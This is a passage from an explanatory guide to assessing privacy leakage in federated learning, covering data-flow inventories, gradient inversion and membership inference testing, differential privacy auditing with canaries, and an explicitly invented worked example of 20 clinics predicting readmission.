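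A second layer of protection would reduce the damage from a compromised chip. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels in this hardware. They argue that data should ideally stay protected even if the hardware fails. Apple likewise does not rely on this hardware alone for an AI service it runs on Google's cloud, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the extra protections.

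Gascón and Raykova's own system, built for statistics about Android's safety features, combines protected hardware with secure aggregation, so no server ever decrypts one phone's contribution. Secure aggregation works there because the servers only have to add numbers. Gboard's training program has to read each message to compute a gradient, so it can't use the same protection. If the hardware protecting that program fails, nothing else prevents Google from reading Maria's message.

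## How to carry out an assessment, from inventory to decision

A development team can assess a federated application in five steps:

1. Record everything that leaves a participant, with one table row per field.
2. Pair each row with every party that could see it.
3. Estimate what that party could learn.
4. Remove the field, make it coarser, combine it with other participants' values, add noise, or refuse to send it.
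5. Repeat the assessment when the model, the cohort or the protocol changes.

The third step is the hardest, because no single method measures leakage. A successful attack proves that at least a certain amount leaks, while differential privacy limits how much can leak, so a careful team uses both.

### Recording what leaves and who sees it

The team should start from actual traffic, because design documents describe only what engineers meant to send. It can run the application on invented records, route one participant's traffic through a computer that decrypts it, and compare the messages with the design. The Dublin researchers found Gboard's telemetry this way. The team should also search the coordinator's disks, log servers and backups, and provoke crashes and lost connections, because the application may send some messages only when something fails.

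Adding an invented record with a unique surname to a participant's data makes it easier to check whether raw data leaves. If the surname turns up outside the participant, the application has sent raw data. If it doesn't, the record may still have left in another form, such as a gradient.

Each row of the inventory lists one field's content, purpose, recipient, frequency, retention and any link to a person. A row labelled "metrics" would be too broad, since an accuracy score and a patient count carry different risks. It helps to fill in the purpose first, because if nobody can name one, the team can delete the field without estimating its risk.

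The observers include the coordinator's staff, its cloud provider, other participants, users of the finished model, and anyone who later steals the stored files. The team notes what each observer already knows and whether that observer could alter the protocol. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) distinguishes attacks on updates from attacks on the trained model. An application usually needs protection against both. The team should also consider what each observer could learn by combining everything they receive, since a patient count and an accuracy score can together reveal a diagnosis.

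In a guest post for RTAU, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, recommends a motivated intruder test at every stage of the data's life. The test assumes an unskilled intruder, who can now do more than before. In a 2025 contest held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), outsiders attacked federated models trained on genetic data. According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), one contestant built a highly successful attack with the help of GPT-4o, an ordinary and already old chatbot model. A team should therefore assume that any observer can get expert help.

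### What an attack or a planted record can prove

If a tester recovers 40 patients' rows from an update, an attacker could recover them too. A better attack might recover more, so the result is a lower bound on leakage.

Each data flow has to be tested with an attack that suits it. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* lists published attacks by type of data and goal. For tabular data, *TabLeak* (Vero, 2023) extracted large parts of the private data at over 90% accuracy from batches of 128. *Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning* (Osterberg Nilsson, Birr Engvall and colleagues) tested attacks on hospital records and other tables, and found that updates computed on few distinct records leaked most. Larger batches reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. The network's design also had a large effect on leakage, so a team can't rely on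 results from someone else's model.

To measure membership inference, testers plant an invented record, called a canary, and check whether an attack can detect it. In the standard method, they train the model many times, with the canary in about half of the runs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attack reports it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without the canary in which the attack reports it anyway. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) turns these rates into the smallest privacy budget that could explain them:

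$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the attack reports the canary in 60 of 500 runs with it and 5 of 500 runs without it. The TPR is 12% and the FPR is 1%, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 12\approx2.5$. But some of the difference may be due to chance. At 95% confidence for each rate, the TPR could be as low as 9.7% and the FPR as high as 2.1%, so the test supports a lower bound of only $\ln(9.7/2.1)\approx1.5$.

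The number of runs also limits the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that the test can establish. Even a perfect attack on these 1,000 runs would prove only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.1, so the test can't reveal that the true value is 10.

Large models cost too much to train hundreds of times, so newer methods plant many canaries in a single run. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detectability without Interference* that the canaries can then interfere with one another and weaken the test. They design canaries that are easy to detect but disturb the others as little as possible. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) instead adds up the evidence from the whole training run and relies on the total being approximately normally distributed.

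*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes a particularly direct audit for federated training, which inserts canaries pointing in random directions into every round of noisy FedAvg. The auditor measures how closely the result aligns with each direction. In a large model, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so one training run can include many canaries.

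### What a privacy budget can guarantee

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. The same inequality, turned round, gives an upper bound:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With a negligible $\delta$, these are the highest possible detection rates:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | If 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged | If 0.1% are wrongly flagged |
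|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4.7 | No useful limit | 11% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The budget also limits how much an attacker's belief can change. If an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee's record was in the data, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 23% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and at most 45% when $\varepsilon$ is 2.

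A single $\varepsilon$ can make the protection look weaker than it is. If the noise follows a normal distribution, and one person's largest effect on the whole training run is $\mu$ times the noise's standard deviation, the exact limit is

$$\text{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Google's English keyboard model had an $\varepsilon$ of 4.7, and the zCDP budget behind it corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.66. The exact limit at a 1% false-positive rate is then about 5%, although $\varepsilon$ alone gives no useful limit there. A team should therefore ask for the noise level and the number of contributions as well as $\varepsilon$.

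The guarantee covers only the results included in the calculation, so adding noise to the model doesn't protect data in an error log. The software may also contain mistakes, which is why *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) tests differential privacy libraries. If a supplier promises an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a sound canary test shows at least 1.5, either the code or the calculation is wrong. If the test gives a lower bound of only 0.2, the true leakage lies between 0.2 and 1, and the test can't narrow that range.

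### Why an average hides the people most exposed

Suppose an attack tries to distinguish 1,000 people whose records were in the data from 1,000 whose records were not. It identifies 20 of the first group with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.5%, hardly better than a coin toss, even though it has revealed that those 20 people's records were in the data.

*ImpMIA* (2025) argues for measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that this measure fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" test because it counts the people an attacker can identify with confidence. Testers should also report results by group, since *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) shows that an attack that guesses a private attribute poorly across a whole dataset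 can guess it very well for a few vulnerable groups.

The NIST contest gives a real example. Four participants trained models on soybean genes to predict the colour of the seed coat, and contestants tried to work out which plants each had used. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, compared a simple test, based on the model's error for each plant, with an attack that combined eight signals. For one participant, with 13 members and 103 outsiders, they found these members while wrongly flagging at most one outsider:

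| Noise during training | Simple test | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| $\varepsilon=200$ | 0 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| $\varepsilon=10$ | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

A team that ran only the simple test at $\varepsilon=200$ would have thought the model safe. The zeros at $\varepsilon=10$ are also weak evidence, since with none detected out of 13, the true detection rate could still be as high as 21%. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that a budget of 10 largely closes the gap that attackers exploit, but NIST reports that the most successful membership attacks did about as well at 10 as at 200 or without noise. The best attack reached 80% against the most vulnerable participant.

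Average accuracy can also exaggerate leakage. If 95% of a table's cells are zero, guessing all zeros is 95% accurate without recovering anyone's record. Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues therefore count the rows that an attack recovers completely, and compare its accuracy with what an attacker could achieve without the gradient. In the soybean contest, attackers recovered under 10% of the genes that could identify individual plants. The organisers gave a second problem, using dog DNA, separately to the AI model Claude and the research organisation MITRE. Both made better use of the data's structure, and accuracy rose to as much as 40%.

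### Tools and guidance

LeakPro is an open-source tool that runs attacks on trained models, federated updates and synthetic data. AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* says the tool grew out of the heart-failure project that IMY reviewed, which left open how likely a model was to leak. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska are partners. *News & Updates*, a project researcher's page, reports that the first phase ended in October 2025 with working attacks on all three. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2*, the second phase runs until November 2027 and should connect attack results to the harm a leak would cause.

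A LeakPro poster shows a risk matrix that scores both likelihood and impact, so a team using it has to consider harm as well as attack accuracy. A failed attack alone is not enough to justify a low likelihood score.

The *PrivacyGuard* framework (2025) converts attack results into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. For the upper bound, NIST's main guide is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), Special Publication 800-226. It arranges the factors to check in a pyramid, describes common "privacy hazards" and comes with sample code. NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page also has code for noisy federated training that works with many kinds of table and needs little configuration.

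The British and American series is a good introduction to attacks and defences, but it does not cover work with real data across several jurisdictions, as its last post, NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, acknowledges. The ICO's *Federated learning* guidance is under review because of a change in British law, so a team should check for a newer version. For medical projects, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives practical advice and warns that federated training can produce a model that is unexpectedly less accurate for some groups.

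### A rule for accepting or refusing a flow

None of this guidance can decide how much risk is acceptable. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," Gary Howarth of NIST said when the agency published its guide. A team should therefore set its rule and its thresholds before it sees any test results. One workable rule is to accept a flow only if all of these hold:

- The application needs the field, and a coarser, pooled or less frequent version would not do.
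- No test recovered a complete record or detected members more often than the threshold allows.
- A control that the observer can't switch off limits what it could learn, or the worst plausible leak would do little harm.
- The people responsible for the data have accepted the remaining risk in writing, for this configuration and a fixed period.

If a condition fails, the team changes the flow and tests it again, or refuses it. Missing evidence counts as a failure.

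The harm a leak would do depends on the application. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference is a real threat only under strict and often improbable conditions, but accepts that membership can be sensitive in itself, for example in an addiction programme. A keyboard developer might therefore reasonably accept a higher detection rate than an addiction clinic should.

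The coordinator should not sign for the participants, because it is one of the observers. In a federation of clinics, the person responsible for patient records at each clinic should sign after consulting the clinic's data protection officer. The lead engineer should separately confirm that the inventory matches the recorded traffic. Phone users can't review such a document, so the company's privacy officer has to sign for the application, ideally after an outside audit.

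### An invented example: 20 clinics

The following clinics, results and thresholds are invented. Twenty clinics want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. They have 24,000 patients for training and another 6,000 for testing, with one row of 15 columns per patient. The model has a fully connected first layer of 64 neurons and about 1,100 parameters in all. A software company acts as coordinator. In each of 50 rounds, every clinic computes a gradient on its next 64 patients.

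The clinics set their threshold at detecting 10% of members when 1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged. The team then records a trial run:

| Field | Purpose | Recipient | Frequency | Kept for | Link to a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Train the model | Coordinator | Every round | 1 year | Computed on 64 patients or fewer |
| Patient count | Weight the average | Coordinator | Every round | 1 year | Changes when one patient joins |
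| Readmission count | Detect imbalance | Coordinator | Every round | 1 year | Subtraction can reveal one outcome |
| Test accuracy | Monitor training | Coordinator | Every round | 1 year | Subtraction can reveal one outcome |
| Column minimum and maximum | Rescale the columns | Coordinator | Once | 1 year | Each may come from one patient |
| Error log | Find faults | Coordinator | After each error | No limit | May contain a whole row |
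| Clinic name and times | Scheduling | Coordinator | Every round | 1 year | None directly |
| Combined model | Start the next round | All clinics and the coordinator | Every round | No limit | May reveal who was in the data |

To test the error log, the team adds an invented patient with a unique surname to one clinic's table and makes the training program crash. The patient's entire row appears in the coordinator's log folder. Nobody needs patient data to find a software fault, and filtering free text is unreliable, so the clinics refuse to send the log. Their software will send one of 30 fixed error codes instead.

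One clinic has 1,217 patients, which makes 19 batches of 64 and a final batch of one. First-layer recovery reconstructs that last patient's row exactly from the gradient, and it recovers 5 of 64 rows from a full batch. The clinics therefore refuse to send individual gradients. Each clinic will use all its patients in every round, and secure aggregation will reveal only the sum of the gradients from at least 17 clinics.

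The combined model still has to pass a membership test. The model is small, so the team can train it 1,000 times, adding an unusual invented patient to the training data in half of the runs. Without noise, an attack on the final model detects the patient in 180 of the 500 runs that include the patient (36%) and raises a false alarm in 5 of the 500 that don't. The detection rate is far above the threshold, so the clinics add noise.

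Each clinic first scales down any patient's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, here called the cap. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 caps to its sum. The team assumes that at most two clinics would help the coordinator, so at least 15 honest clinics contribute noise to every sum:

$$5\times\sqrt{15}\approx19\text{ caps}$$

Over 50 rounds, this gives each patient an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 with a $\delta$ of one in a million. The detection rate can't exceed 7.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, and the exact formula lowers that limit to 2.5%. When the team repeats the canary test, the attack detects the patient in 9 runs and raises 5 false alarms. That difference could easily be chance, so the test shows no sign of a software fault. Accuracy falls from 78% to 77%.

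The clinics accept the combined model and record two remaining risks. A patient treated at two of the clinics contributes twice, which raises that patient's $\varepsilon$ to about 4.1 and the exact limit to 5.5%. The clinics can't find these patients without comparing their records, so they can't easily remove the duplicates.

The noise also doesn't hide facts about a whole clinic. An average clinic has 1,200 patients and can move the sum by up to 1,200 caps, which noise of 19 caps barely hides. If a clinic misses a round, the others might work out that its readmission rate is unusually high. The clinics accept this because they already publish their readmission rates, but competing banks might well refuse the same flow.

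These are the decisions for all eight fields:

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Send only as part of a noisy sum | Tests recovered complete rows |
| Patient count | Replace with one rounded total | Training needs only the approximate total |
| Readmission count | Remove | Training doesn't use it |
| Test accuracy | Pool every tenth round, with noise | Only the overall score matters |
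| Column minimum and maximum | Replace with fixed ranges, such as ages 0 to 110 | The real limits may belong to single patients |
| Error log | Refuse | It exposed a complete row |
| Clinic name and times | Accept, as dates kept for 30 days | The clinics' membership is public |
| Combined model | Accept with the recorded risks | Noise keeps detection below the threshold |

Noise with a standard deviation of 20 patients changes the accuracy score by only about 0.3 percentage points. All 20 clinics sign the decisions for one year.

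### What the protections cost

The example loses little accuracy because it spreads the noise over 24,000 patients and has few columns. Hiding a whole clinic would require about 1,200 times as much noise, and the noise in each parameter of the average gradient would then be nearly as large as the cap. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that noise of this kind made training fail when only five organisations took part.

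Genetic data are at the other extreme. Each participant in the NIST contest had data on roughly 50 to 200 individuals, with thousands of columns, and added its own noise. De Carvalho Bertoli measured an accuracy of about 93% without noise, 80 to 85% at $\varepsilon=200$, and 16 to 47% at $\varepsilon=10$, where guessing would score about 25%. NIST found that models too noisy to do their task could still fail membership tests, and recommends reducing the number of columns before adding noise.

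How much noise reduces accuracy also depends on the type of model. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) predicted heart disease from the records of 660,427 people in four Swedish counties. Noise reduced the accuracy of logistic regression more than that of a small neural network. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a coordinator add up updates without decrypting them, kept accuracy close to that of ordinary central training but required more computation. Like secure aggregation, it protects only the individual updates.

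Debugging also becomes slower. If one clinic records length of stay in hours instead of days, the coordinator sees only that the shared model has got worse. Each clinic can run the same checks on its columns before training and report a pass or a fail, which adds a small data flow to the inventory. Engineers can reproduce many faults with invented patient records, but they will have to work with the clinic's staff on the others.

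Corrupted updates are a harder problem, because secure aggregation hides a faulty or malicious clinic's update along with all the others. The cap limits honest mistakes, but each clinic applies it to its own update, so a malicious clinic can ignore it. The coordinator could look for the clinic responsible by comparing sums from groups of five clinics, but that would violate the minimum of 17. It could also train the model 20 more times, leaving out a different clinic each time. Each patient's data would then contribute to 20 runs instead of one, and $\varepsilon$ would rise from 2 to about 10.

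A better first step is for each clinic to test the shared model on its own patient data and report any sudden drop in accuracy. A drop shows when the damage happened but not who caused it. The clinics have to decide beforehand whether they would weaken the privacy protection to find out.

### When to repeat the assessment

The signed decision applies to one configuration. The team should repeat the affected tests if it changes the network, the columns, the batch size, the number of local steps, the minimum cohort or the noise. Changes in membership also matter, because if three clinics left, the rest would have no margin for dropouts. The assessment also needs an expiry date because attacks improve.

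The traffic recording and the search for the invented surname are quick enough to repeat for every software release, and they would catch an update that switches log copying back on. For image models, the feasibility probe can show which changes warrant testing with a full attack.

Retraining on the same patients' records increases their privacy loss, even if the code stays the same. If the clinics trained a new model on those records every year, $\varepsilon$ would be about 4.6 after five years instead of 2. Someone therefore has to keep a running total of the privacy loss for each group of patients and stop using their records when the total reaches the agreed limit.
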